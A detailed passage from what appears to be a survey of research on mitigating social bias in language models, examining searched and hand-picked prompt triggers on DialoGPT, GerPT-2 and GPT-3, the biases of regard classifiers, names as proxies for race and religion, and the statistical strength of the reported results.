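This calculation uses rounded figures, so it cannot show exactly what the researchers did, but rounding is enough to explain the remaining differences.

Dividing by √100 shows how precisely 100 random splits estimate the average random gap, which is already expected to be zero. It does not show how often a random split produces a gap as large as the real one. The z-score would also grow with the number of splits, so 10,000 splits of the same answers would give a z-score of about 230 without any new evidence about DialoGPT. If none of the 100 random splits matched the real gap, that would show at most that a gap that large occurs by chance about 1% of the time or less.

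Based on the corrected figures, DialoGPT's race gap is probably real, but the evidence is moderate. The gender gap could easily be due to chance, since random splits would produce a gap that large about 20% of the time.

It is easy to compare a gap with the wrong measure of noise. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe a related mistake in an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*, a test of bias in decisions about hiring, loans and medical urgency. They had compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs on identical input. The spread of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, so their ratio of 2.4, which they had taken for substantial bias, was close to what noise alone would give.

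The standard deviation of 0.03 also gives a rough way to judge the triggers. If there are about 2,000 answers for a group before a trigger is added and another 2,000 after, chance should again produce differences of around 0.03 between the two sets. Average regard rose by 0.15 to 0.26 for the four groups, five to nine times as much.

A change in the gap depends on four sets of texts, so it is noisier than a single gap, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 × √2, or 0.04. The race gap changed direction, moving by 0.08 in total, or about two standard deviations. The gender gap moved by 0.04, or about one standard deviation. The unseen names alone have fewer texts, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.055. For those names, the race gap moved by 0.10 and the gender gap by 0.08, or 1.8 and 1.5 standard deviations.

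The rise in level is therefore well supported, but the closing of the gap is much less so. Even after mitigation, the results are compatible with a true gap of 0.05 in either direction, which is larger than the gender gap the trigger was meant to close. More answers per name would reduce part of this uncertainty. Testing more names would also help, because names within a group differ from each other. So would testing several triggers from separate searches, since each result here comes from a single trigger.

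### Triggers found with one group's names

Sheng and colleagues also ran searches with names from only one group, such as women's names or Black names. They report in an appendix, without figures, that the resulting triggers could be effective for names from other groups, but that triggers worked better across groups when the search used a mixture of names. This is the experiment's closest test of generalisation, because names from a different group are a harder test than more names from the same group.

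The search objective makes both parts of the finding plausible. A search with one group's names maximises S(1), the combined score for that group, which rises as neutral and positive sentences become more probable and negative ones less so. S(1) does not penalise positive sentences about other groups. The target sentences also differ between groups only in the name, so a trigger that makes "was known for her kindness" more probable after "Shanice" is likely to do much the same after "Molly".

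Some triggers will still depend on the names used in the search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trigger A raises the score by 12 for Black names and by 4 for White names, while trigger B raises it by 10 for both. A search with only Black names would choose A. A search with equal numbers of Black and White names would choose B, because its gains add up to 20 and A's add up to 16. Mixing groups makes the search less likely to choose a trigger that works for one group and does little for the other, although the search still doesn't optimise for equality.

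The mixed triggers might also work better because the search used more names, whatever groups they came from. If each group contributes 16 names, a search with two groups uses 32 instead of 16. Comparing a search on 16 names from one group with a search on eight names from each of two groups would distinguish between the two explanations.

Recent work on larger models supports the idea that a name's group makes little difference to many of their answers. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2 for advice about health, salaries and the law, with and without a note giving the user's first name. For each question, they measured how much the name changed the answer. Across questions, the changes caused by Black names and by White names correlated at about 0.99,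 so the models were reacting mainly to the presence of a name and much less to the group associated with it.

A trigger that changes how a model responds to names in general would therefore probably carry over from one group to another. The comparison is indirect, because these were yes-or-no answers and salary figures instead of descriptions of people. A small but consistent gap can also exist despite a strong correlation, and mitigation triggers are supposed to close such gaps.

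### What a name stands for

The unseen names tested whether the triggers work for new names of the same kind. They came from the same published list as the seen ones, and some are almost the same name. The list of Black women's names includes Jasmine, Jasmin, Jazmine and Jazmin, and the list of White women's names includes Caitlin, Kaitlin, Kaitlyn and Katelyn. If 16 of a group's 40 names are drawn at random, there is an 86% chance that four such spellings are divided between the seen and unseen names. A stricter test would keep all the spellings of a name on the same side of the split, or take the unseen names from another source.

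The paper calls the 80 names popular, but Levitt and Dubner chose them for being distinctive. ABC News' *Top 20 'Whitest' and 'Blackest' Names* (2006) reprinted the list under that description. Most Black Americans do not have such names. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York State from 1994 to 2012 had a name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did. Anthony, Ashley and Joshua were common names among both Black and White children.

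Two names on the Black list, Kiara and Jasmine, did not belong mostly to Black children in New York. Names like these would tend to make the measured gap smaller than the gap between clearly Black and clearly White names. Gaddis also asked several thousand Americans which race they associated with various names. They were less likely to identify Jalen and Nia as Black than DaShawn and Tanisha. Black mothers with more education more often choose names like Jalen and Nia, and those with less education more often choose names like DaShawn and Tanisha. Jalen and Nia are among the 80 names that Sheng and colleagues used.

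**Class.** This link between names and education seriously complicates a test of regard, because regard measures social respect, and people often respect those with more money and education. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected about 152,000 judgements of names from 11,530 people in the United States. On average, respondents thought that people with typically Black names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with typically White names. Two of the five surveys included names from the *Freakonomics* list. In one of these, respondents were told the person's degree and still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names, although the difference was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

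Language models can make the same association, though they vary widely. Morla and colleagues gave four models and ten volunteers 30 names and no other information. All of them identified the intended race every time. The volunteers judged typically Black names to be of lower status in 56% of ratings, and never judged typically White names that way. One model judged 93% of the Black names to be of lower status, and another judged none to be. The volunteers also rated Black names less familiar, at an average of 3.01 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for White names.

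DialoGPT's race gap could therefore partly be a class gap. If so, a trigger that closes the gap for Shanice and DeShawn might work by weakening an association between their names and poverty. It would not necessarily help a Black lawyer called Anthony, whose race the prompt indicates by something other than his name, and it could also help White people whose names suggest a working-class background. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases because it did not vary class and race separately.

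A trigger that stops a chatbot from demeaning someone called Shanice is useful to her whether the cause is race, class or an unfamiliar name. But the cause matters for predicting who else will benefit.

**Age.** Names also go in and out of fashion, so they suggest when someone was born. Their class associations change too. In Slate, Levitt and Dubner describe how names spread from richer, better-educated parents to poorer ones. Heather, one of the 20 White women's names in the DialoGPT experiment, was among the most popular girls' names in 1980 but had become typical of low-income White families by the 1990s. Sheng and colleagues did not control for age. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for associations between names and age by giving models sentences with a blank for the name, such as one about a person who has just turned 45.

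A language model also handles names differently because of tokenization, which has no equivalent among people. Some names are a single token in its vocabulary, while others take several. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, found that White names and men's names are more likely to be single tokens, largely because they appear more often in the text developers use to build models. GPT-2, the basis of DialoGPT, shows a similar pattern.

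To find out whether this affects behaviour, they used multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, in which the person's name should not affect the answer. They added wrong answers containing particular words, such as "violent", and recorded how often each word misled the model for each of 686 names. They then tried to predict from these records which of two groups a name belonged to. If a model treated the groups alike, the accuracy would be about 50%. For BERT, it was close to 100% for most pairs of groups, both when the names differed in race but had the same gender and number of tokens, and when they differed in number of tokens but had the same race and gender. GPT-2 showed the same tendency, but more weakly.

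Part of what looks like a race gap may be due to how a model splits names into tokens. The imbalance persists in newer models. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examined nearly half a million first names and the vocabularies of 12 language models. Frequent and short names were much more likely to be single tokens, but differences between demographic groups remained after the study accounted for frequency and length.

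*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (2023) collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, and found wide variation even among names of the same race and gender. Such variation may partly explain why, before any trigger was added, DialoGPT's gender gap was 0.02 for the seen names and 0.06 for the unseen ones, even though the names were split at random. Sampling noise could also explain the difference.

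Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, raise a broader objection to using names as stand-ins for groups. The associations depend on place and time. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. Many names reveal nothing about gender or race, and a binary list of women's and men's names leaves out non-binary people. The paper also distinguishes between the group a person belongs to and the group that others perceive. The perceived group is more relevant to a chatbot test, which concerns how a model reacts to a name. A researcher can check directly which group a model infers from a name by asking it.

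### Names and other signs of a group

Tonneau and colleagues did this check and found that models often infer very little from a name. Given a typically Black name, GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black in only 8.6% to 35.6% of cases, depending on the list the name came from. It did so in 99.3% of cases when the prompt stated that the user was Black. Names may therefore signal the group much more weakly in a trigger test than phrases such as "The Black person", which Sheng and colleagues used with GPT-2.

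The study also used 14.8 million prompts to compare names with other ways of indicating race. It tested three lists of mostly different names, explicit descriptions, past conversations with users from each group, and questions rewritten in African American English. For each pair of methods, the researchers calculated how closely the resulting shifts in the models' answers matched for the same racial group.

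| Comparison within the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One list of names and another | 0.99 |
| Names and explicit descriptions | 0.84 |
| Past conversations and other cues | 0.7 |
| African American English and other cues | 0.49 |

If DialoGPT behaved similarly, it is unsurprising that its triggers also worked on unseen names. New names are the easiest case to generalise to, because models respond to one list of names almost exactly as they do to another. The correlation for dialect is much lower, so success with names is weak evidence that triggers will work when a user's way of writing indicates the group.

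The direction of the bias can also change with how race is indicated. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task the researchers tested, at least one way of indicating race made the answers favour Black users and another made them favour White users, by margins too large to be explained by sampling noise. OLMo2 never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet its answers differed more between that dialect and standard English than those of the other two models. A trigger that made the model treat names equally could leave this difference unchanged, because the difference does not depend on the model identifying a user's race.

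## A German trigger for gender bias, and its transfer to GPT-3

Sheng and colleagues reported only one mitigation trigger for each pair of groups, so their results can't show how much depends on the luck of the search. Kraft (2021), in *Triggering Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Hamburg, ran the same kind of search three times for gender and compared the results. Kraft also adapted the method to German, tried one trigger on a much larger model, and tested the triggers on prompts about people's jobs, which Sheng and colleagues had left out of their GPT-2 evaluation.

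The main model was GerPT-2, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 adapted to German. Kraft translated the ten bias contexts and combined them with "Die Frau" (the woman) and "Der Mann" (the man). GerPT-2 generated about 1,000 texts for each gender without a trigger and about 1,000 more with each of the three triggers. Kraft, Zorn and colleagues later published the bias measurements with fresh samples in *Measuring Gender Bias in German Language Generation* (2022), but left out the trigger experiments.

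### A German classifier and its own biases

No regard classifier existed for German, so Kraft built one. In an online survey, 75 people wrote 1,157 short descriptions of a person, and five students labelled each one for regard. Their average kappa was 0.80, compared with 0.40 for the English annotators in 2020. The instructions probably account for part of the difference. Sheng and colleagues had asked annotators to judge the effect on most people, while Kraft asked for the annotators' own opinions and offered fewer answer options. When five other people labelled the same German sentences under the English instructions, kappa was 0.56.

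The finished classifier matched the majority label for 78% of test sentences, about as often as the English classifier. On text generated by GerPT-2, it matched the majority label 77% of the time, and 90% of the time when all annotators agreed. It typically erred by labelling sentences about jobs as neutral, even "The man had a job as a pimp".

Kraft trained the classifier on sentences written by people and used a separate set, generated by GerPT-2, for the trigger search. In the English test, some of the classifier's training sentences also served as targets in the search, so the German test was cleaner in this respect.

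To check whether the classifier itself was biased, Kraft took 966 sentences about "the person" and changed only the words that identify the person. Any difference in the labels must therefore come from the classifier. Kraft compared the labels with a chi-squared test, whose statistic grows with the number of texts. Dividing the statistic by that number and taking the square root gives Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (the two groups receive the same mix of labels) to 1 (the labels separate them completely).

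| Identical sentences about | Cramér's V |
|---|---|
| Women and men, first version of the classifier | 0.22 |
| Women and men, final version | 0.02 |
| German and Turkish men, final version | 0.13 |
| German and Turkish women, final version | 0.16 |

The first version of the classifier, which only Kraft and colleagues describe, had learned a gender bias from its training data. Many survey sentences contained gendered words, such as the feminine form of "account manager". The researchers gave each of these sentences a matching subject and assigned "the man" or "the woman" to the rest so that the two were roughly balanced. This almost eliminated the bias. The correction was important because the original bias was larger than the gender gap the classifier was supposed to measure. In the text GerPT-2 wrote in respect contexts, before any trigger was added, that gap had a V of only 0.14.

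The final classifier still treated nationalities unequally, labelling the same sentences neutral more often when they were about Turkish people. It therefore understates a model's hostility towards Turks if those sentences are hostile, and its friendliness if they are friendly. Kraft concluded that nobody should use the classifier to compare nationalities.

The source of this bias is unclear. The survey accepted only native-level speakers of German, most of them white and well educated, and the balancing covered only gender. The classifier also relies on a multilingual language model trained by other developers, which may have brought its own associations. Such associations are common in German models. *Bias at a Second Glance* (2022) found that German versions of BERT and GPT-2 linked pleasant words more strongly with German names than with foreign ones.

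The check takes little effort and applies to any classifier of this kind. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) still uses the English regard classifier from 2019, but only for gender and race, on the grounds that its training covered only those. Training on a group is not enough to prevent bias, since the first version of Kraft's classifier was trained on sentences describing women and men and was still biased between them.

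### Three searches, three different gaps

Kraft had GerPT-2 write 400 descriptions, asked five people to label them, and used the 146 on which all five agreed as the search targets. Each target needed a version for each gender, because German nouns for people usually change with gender (a male manager is a "Leiter" and a female manager is a "Leiterin"). Kraft reused the objective from 2020.

Kraft shuffled the targets differently before each search, and the three resulting triggers have no words in common. Kraft names each trigger after its first word.

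| Trigger | Rough meaning of its words | Gender gap in respect contexts | Gender gap in occupation contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | More positive texts about women | Not significant |
| Aschenkeller | Ash cellar, Kempten (a town), good, merchant, diversity | Not significant | Not significant |
| Weibchen | Female animal, zodiac sign, kindness profile, Erlangen (a city), mineral | Smaller | New gap, against men |
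| Vitamin | Vitamin, Kneipp (a priest who influenced alternative medicine), modern times, recommend, classic, restful | More positive texts about women | Not significant |

All three triggers made negative texts much rarer and positive texts more common, especially in respect contexts, where about 40% of the texts about each gender had been negative. The overall improvement therefore does not depend on one lucky search for a trigger.

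The effect on the gap seems to vary with the search. With Vitamin, the differences in negative texts disappeared, but texts about women were still more often positive. Across all three labels, V in respect contexts fell only from 0.14 to 0.11. Weibchen introduced a gap in occupation contexts because it reduced negative job descriptions mainly for women. The objective allows this because it sums both groups' gains, regardless of how they are divided.

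The evidence for that new gap is modest. Its p-value is 0.02, and Kraft made six such comparisons between the genders, covering three triggers in two kinds of context. Even if the triggers affected both genders equally, there would be roughly an 11% chance that at least one of the six would have a p-value this low. The evidence is stronger for the gap that remained under Vitamin, which has a p-value of about 0.002.

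The result for Aschenkeller also does not prove that the gap is zero. With fewer than 500 texts per gender in each kind of context, the analysis could easily miss a difference of five percentage points. The occupation results are even weaker, because the classifier labelled most job descriptions neutral regardless of the job.

The prompts may also have exaggerated the original gap. Kraft points out that German news reports often use "Der Mann" for an unnamed suspect. One of the translated contexts makes this worse because "wurde wahrgenommen als" can mean either "was thought of as" or "was noticed when". GerPT-2 completed it with a man who was noticed firing a gun at a group of teenagers. A trigger that suppresses crime reports would narrow the gap for "the man" but might do little for a man the prompt calls Thomas or "my neighbour". Kraft used the same two phrases in the search and in the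 test, so the thesis doesn't show whether the trigger works for other ways of referring to a man.

### Stereotypes that count as positive

GerPT-2's preference for women puzzled Kraft, because many of its texts about women were plainly sexist. To find out what the regard scores concealed, Kraft read the texts, chose three themes, and compiled a list of keywords for each: caring for family and home, sexualisation, and violence or crime. Kraft then counted the texts that contained a keyword and checked every match by hand. These are the shares without a trigger:

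| Theme | Texts about women | Texts about men |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiving | 12.6% | 4.3% |
| Sexualisation | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Violence or crime | 0.7% | 4.7% |

Even the 0.8% overstates how often GerPT-2 sexualised men, because in all of those texts the man was coercing someone else.

Under all three triggers, sexualised and criminal descriptions almost vanished for both genders. This is good evidence of a real improvement, because the keyword counts do not depend on the regard classifier. Kraft also searched the new texts for other expressions of the same themes and found no need to extend the keyword lists.

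The caregiving stereotype survived all three triggers. Kraft gives figures for Aschenkeller, the trigger that had done best on regard:

| Share of positive texts that mention caregiving | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| Aschenkeller | 11.7% | 2.8% |

Before the trigger, a positive text about a woman was 1.6 times as likely to mention caregiving as one about a man. Afterwards it was about four times as likely. This change is uncertain, because the 6.7% for men represents only about 14 texts. But the stereotype remained after the regard gap had closed, which makes this a clear case of masking.

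**Benevolent sexism.** In 1996, the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske distinguished hostile sexism, which is contempt for women, from benevolent sexism, which idealises women as pure, warm and caring and holds that men should protect them. Benevolent sexists feel positively about women, but their views imply that women are weaker and less competent, and tie them to subordinate roles. According to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), people who score high on one form usually score high on the other. A model that describes women more warmly than men may therefore still be sexist.

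An objective built on regard cannot reduce this kind of bias. It scores "devoted mother" for a woman and "brilliant engineer" for a man as equally positive, so it rewards a trigger for making either description more probable. Penalising the gap in regard would not help, because the two descriptions score the same. A penalty on differences in word choice would detect the pattern.

The search used the same target sentences for both genders except for the gendered words, so it did not optimise for more caregiving in texts about women. GerPT-2 already associated women with care, and the trigger did not counter that association.

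The two accounts of the experiment differ on how often caregiving texts are positive. In the thesis, the classifier labelled 21% of them as positive for women and 29% for men, and about half as neutral. Kraft and colleagues put the positive share at 80–90%. This discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, because the objective rewards both neutral and positive text.

The English models behave similarly. Kraft and colleagues found that caregiving appeared in 23% of the English GPT-2's positive texts about women and 6% of those about men. Since the English triggers of 2020 were made with the same objective, they probably did not correct this kind of stereotype either. Other measures of tone do not solve the problem, and they can contradict each other. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) applied regard, sentiment and toxicity to GPT-2's texts about women and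 men, and each measure led to a different conclusion about whether the model was biased.

Kraft proposed adding social status to regard as a second dimension, so that "The woman worked as a secretary" would no longer count simply as neutral. Kraft and colleagues recommend combining regard with a closer reading of the texts.

Newer models also show favourable biases that a test for hostility would miss. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 posts about personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They rewrote each post with every combination of male and female for the writer and the other person, then asked four models, including GPT-5 mini, for a verdict.

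Changing a person's gender altered between 5% and 19% of verdicts, depending on the model, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured women. The other person's gender had the larger effect. When that person was a woman instead of a man, the odds that a model blamed the writer were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high. In one post, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because of the cost. All four models excused him when the partner was a man, but three blamed him when the partner was a woman.

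Sharma and colleagues see this as consistent with a protective attitude towards women, which overlaps with benevolent sexism. The study shows that unequal treatment can take a friendly form in models much newer than GerPT-2. It does not show that these models still describe women as carers, because judging a quarrel is a different task from describing a person.

### The triggers change people's jobs

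Kraft also counted the job titles in 500 occupation texts for each gender. Without a trigger, GerPT-2 often described women as secretaries, nurses and cleaners, and men as caretakers, electricians and managers. "Nurse" ranked as high in the women's list as "physician" did in the men's.

The Aschenkeller trigger contains "Kaufmann", the German word for a merchant, and with it the texts gave both women and men sales jobs more often. The share of women's texts with the title "saleswoman" rose by 33.0 percentage points. For men, "merchant" rose by 8.6 points and "salesman" by 7.9. It is unclear from the thesis whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but the charts on Kraft's poster for *Triggering Models* show that they are percentage points. The scale for women's jobs runs to 10% without the trigger and to 40% with it.

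Under this trigger, "manager", "boss" and "head" dropped out of the 20 most common jobs for men, while the women's list still contained no leadership roles. The lists became more alike in status partly because men lost senior positions, which Mittelstadt and colleagues would call levelling down.

With its health-related words, the Vitamin trigger led GerPT-2 to give people more medical jobs but kept the old gender hierarchy. "Nurse" rose by 14.6 points for women and "physician" by 13.8 points for men. The shift also affected texts that were not about jobs, such as one that described a woman as a symbol of relaxation and well-being. A trigger made of pleasant words does not guarantee a pleasant text, however, as GerPT-2 also described one man as a leading doctor of the Nazi period.

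The English experiments left open whether triggers reduce bias only by changing the subject. Weibchen cut negative regard, and Kraft noticed no shift in content, so a large shift is apparently not necessary. But Kraft checked mainly by counting job titles and reading examples, which could miss subtler shifts. Weibchen was also the trigger that introduced a new gap.

Kraft considered the content shift serious enough to rule out triggers in products for the public, and compared it to the similar effect that positive words had in prompts about Muslims. One suggested remedy was to add a term to the search that penalises triggers that lower the model's scores on general language tests. That would protect the model's abilities but might not prevent a shift like this one, since a model could pass such tests and still describe one in three women as a saleswoman.

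### From GerPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a paid interface, which ruled out a gradient search. Developers could use triggers with GPT-3 only if triggers found on another model also worked on it. Kraft tested this with the trigger Aschenkeller on the largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which has 175 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as GerPT-2. Because OpenAI charged for every token, Kraft kept the samples small, at just over 200 texts per gender with the trigger and about as many without it.

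The trigger's effect on the level of negativity carried over to GPT-3. In respect contexts, about 40% of the model's texts were negative without the trigger, and roughly half as many were with it. Even with only about 200 texts per condition, both genders combined, a drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment provides little evidence about the trigger's effect on the gender gap, because GPT-3 had no significant gap without the trigger. With the trigger, the difference in negative texts shrank in occupation contexts. The differences in positive texts grew in both kinds of context, and in respect contexts, women now received more of the negative texts than men. None of these differences was significant. With 100 to 120 texts per gender in each kind of context, the margin of error for a gap in negative texts is between 11 and 14 percentage points, so the trigger could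 have closed or opened a moderate gap without the test detecting it. The direction of the original gap is also uncertain, because the sample in the thesis leaned slightly towards men, while the 500 texts per gender that Kraft and colleagues later collected leaned towards women, again not significantly.

The caregiving stereotype persisted in GPT-3 too. Before the trigger, caregiving appeared in 26.2% of its positive texts about women. GPT-3 described one woman as a "beloved, attentive mother" and one man as "the greatest mathematician of his time". All three themes became less common with the trigger, but GPT-3 still portrayed women as carers more often than it did men. The evidence on sexualisation is limited, since 2.0% of 204 texts is only about four.

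The shift towards sales jobs also carried over to GPT-3, where it affected both genders about equally. "Saleswoman", "merchant" and "businesswoman" together rose by 21 points for women, and "merchant" and "salesman" by 23 points for men. GPT-3 was evidently responding to the ordinary meaning of "Kaufmann", and it may have responded to "good" and "diversity" in the same way. This may help explain why the trigger worked on a model that wasn't used in the search, since a trigger that works through the meaning of its words should transfer more easily than one that exploits a quirk of a single model. Testing those words separately, or testing a string of friendly words chosen without a search, would show how much the search contributed.

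Other research on transfer has had mixed results. *RLPrompt* (2022) used trial and error instead of gradients to find prompts for ordinary tasks, such as making a sentence more positive. Many of the best prompts were gibberish, yet they kept much of their effect on other models, and some worked as well or better on larger ones. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested triggers on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently, even within the same model family.

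Searched prompts still strongly affect recent models. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for readable instructions unrelated to the task, using models of up to 27 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks with these instructions, compared with 68.0% with prompts that a standard tool had optimised for each task. But the effects depended heavily on the combination of model, benchmark and prompt.

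Kraft successfully transferred one trigger between two models that only continue a text. Kraft published the triggers, the classifier and the data in the repository *bias in german nlg*, so anyone can repeat the test on a current model.

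## Hand-picked positive words for religious groups and nationalities

Kraft's German trigger probably worked on GPT-3 partly through the ordinary meaning of words such as "good", so a developer might do as well by choosing positive words by hand instead of searching for a trigger. Two groups tried something similar. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, used positive adjectives to make GPT-3 write less violent text about Muslims. Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, used two positive adjectives to make GPT-2 write more positively about 193 nationalities.

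Anyone can read a hand-picked trigger and make a fair guess at its side effects. It also needs no access to a model's weights, so it works on models such as GPT-3. But it isn't optimised, because a person can try only a few dozen words.

Phrases such as "Muslims are hard-working" and "hopeful French people" describe the group itself, unlike most triggers found by search, so the prompt already contains something favourable about the group when the model starts writing. A developer has to know which group the prompt is about to add such words.

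### Fifty adjectives for one prompt

Abid and colleagues had GPT-3 continue the words "Two Muslims walked into a", a common opening for a joke, 100 times. They counted a continuation as violent if it contained any of 26 keywords, such as "bomb", "shot" or "terrorist". By this measure, 66 were violent. The rates for other religious groups were far lower. Stanford HAI's *Rooting Out Anti-Muslim Bias in Popular Language Model GPT-3* (2021), an article from the institute where two of the researchers worked, puts Christians and Sikhs at 20%, and Jews, Buddhists and atheists below 10%. The paper by Abid and colleagues gives 13–15% for Christians.

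Even when the prompt described a peaceful setting ("Two Muslims walked into a mosque to worship peacefully"), the continuations were consistently violent. The most reliable remedy was to put a short sentence of praise before the prompt, an idea the researchers took from the universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues. With "Muslims are hard-working" in front, about 80% of continuations were non-violent.

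To compare adjectives, the researchers drew 50 at random from a ready-made list of positive words and generated 500 continuations, which is ten per adjective if they were divided evenly. The share of violent continuations fell from 66% to 46% on average. The researchers then generated another 120 continuations with the six best adjectives, and 20% of these were violent.

The second round is essential to this result because, with only ten texts per adjective, chance can strongly affect the scores. If all 50 adjectives had the same true rate of 46%, the six with the best scores in the first round would still have averaged about 20% in that round, but about 46% in the second. They stayed at 20%, so these six adjectives did work better than the rest, at least for this prompt. Abid and colleagues did not try them on other prompts about Muslims.

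They stress that 20% is still higher than the rate for other religious groups. The evidence for this is weak in the comparison with Christians, because if the Christian figure rests on about 100 texts, the difference of five to seven percentage points has a margin of error of about ten points. The difference from the groups below 10% is unlikely to be due to chance.

Words that mean the opposite of violence were not the most effective. "Calm" made no significant difference, while "hard-working" and "luxurious" did well. The researchers thought these two worked because they moved the text towards a particular subject. With "Muslims are luxurious", GPT-3 often wrote about money. In one text two Muslims receive a huge restaurant bill, and in another they each order $200,000 worth of whisky. Abid and colleagues concluded that the method may not be a general solution.

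The examples also show a weakness in the keyword count. Of the five "luxurious" texts in the paper, one describes two Muslims robbing a bank and pointing guns at people, but it would count as non-violent because it contains none of the keywords. Another has two Muslims ordering "shots of vodka", which would count as violent because of the word "shot". Five examples are too few to show how common such errors were, but a trigger that changes the subject of the text could easily change the error rate too, since a story about an expensive bar is more likely to mention shots of vodka than a story about a mosque.

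The count also doesn't distinguish attackers from victims. A text in which someone attacks two Muslims counts as violent, even though it doesn't describe them negatively. Its regard would be neutral under the 2019 guidelines of Sheng and colleagues.

Abid and colleagues also measured the bias in two other ways. In one, they gave GPT-3 an analogy to finish. The example pair was "audacious" and "boldness", and the model had to supply a matching noun for "Muslim". In 23% of cases it answered "terrorist" or a related word. In the other, they used GPT-3 to expand short photo captions into longer stories, which tended to become violent when the caption mentioned a headscarf. They did not report results for either measure with the adjectives added to the prompt, so the adjectives may have left both patterns in place.

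Few others have followed up on this approach. In *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Mitigating Cultural Bias Against Arabs and Muslims*, Asseri, Abdelaziz and Al-Wabil (2025) found eight studies published from 2020 to 2024 that used prompts to reduce such bias. Only the one by Abid and colleagues used positive adjectives.

### When the prompt gives a name instead of the word "Muslim"

The headscarf stories suggest that a fix for the word "Muslim" may not work for prompts that indicate religion in some other way. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (Hemmatian and Varshney, 2022) tested whether a fix that works for a group's label also works for its members. The fix involved no trigger. OpenAI had retrained GPT-3 on human ratings to produce the Instruct series, which wrote less toxic text.

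The researchers registered their plans before collecting data. They started with 600 prompts that named a religion, half of the form "A Muslim walked into a" and half of the form "Two Muslims walked into a", with equivalents for Christians and Hindus. Another 480 prompts replaced the label with made-up full names, such as Ayman Elamin, that combined first and last names common in each religion. Two more experiments of the same design used the names of male American celebrities from non-violent fields. The researchers counted a text as violent only if the person in the prompt committed a violent crime.

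If they divided the prompts evenly, each religion had 200 prompts with labels and 160 with each kind of name. These are the numbers of violent texts, with the percentages that follow from that assumption:

| | Label | Made-up names | Celebrity names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 5 (2.5%) | 18 (11.3%) | 9 (5.6%) |
| Christian | 0 | 8 (5.0%) | 1 (0.6%) |
| Hindu | 0 | 4 (2.5%) | 4 (2.5%) |

With labels, the bias had almost vanished. Hemmatian and Varshney warn that this could be a floor effect, because groups can't differ much when a model writes hardly any violent texts. All five violent texts were about Muslims, which would happen only about 0.4% of the time if each text were equally likely to be about any of the three religions. So a small bias probably remained.

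Made-up names raised the share of violent texts from 0.8% to 6.3% across the three religions, and from 2.5% to 11.3% for Muslims. Both increases are too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that the gap between the religions also widened. The paper reports a highly significant difference between Muslims and Christians, but its figures match the totals for all three kinds of prompt combined, which are 32 violent texts for Muslims and 9 for Christians. For made-up names alone, the counts were 18 and 8, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

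Part of the increase may have nothing to do with religion. "Two Muslims walked into a" sounds like a joke, while a full name followed by "walked into a" sounds like a crime report, which would explain why violent texts became more common for Christian and Hindu names too. But the change in wording would not explain why the kind of violence differed by religion. Of the violent texts about Muslims, eight mentioned bombs and 13 mentioned terrorism, while none of those about Christians or Hindus mentioned either. Armed robbery was about equally common for all three groups.

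GPT-3's continuations evidently reflected the religion implied by the names. A simple classifier, given only the continuation, identified the prompt's religion almost as well when the prompt used made-up names as when it used labels. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.79–0.85 for names and 0.85–0.87 for labels.

Celebrity names led to less violence than made-up ones, perhaps because the model had some information about the people named. One completion had a journalist introduce himself at a newspaper office, but another correctly described a different man as a journalist and still had him carry a bomb into a hospital.

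OpenAI's training had still made violent texts much less common. Hemmatian and Varshney used a stricter definition of violence than Abid and colleagues, so their 11.3% for Muslim names is not directly comparable with the earlier 66%. In Hemmatian and Varshney's data, 27% of the violent texts had someone else as the perpetrator, and in 16% it was unclear whether the act was a crime. Even if the stricter definition excluded 43% of the violent texts about people with Muslim names, counting them would raise the rate to only about 20%.

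*Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023), a larger follow-up, used 1,200 prompts with religious labels and 960 with made-up names. As in the earlier study, the Instruct version of GPT-3 wrote several times as many violent texts for names as for labels. But its successor, ChatGPT, wrote violent texts at rates closer to those of the original GPT-3, and its bias against Muslims was especially strong when the prompt used the label. Only Christians had a low rate with labels, and their rate was no longer low with names.

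The protection for labels therefore did not carry over from one version of the model to a later version from the same company. Developers who rely on a trigger or a fix made by training have to retest it whenever the model changes.

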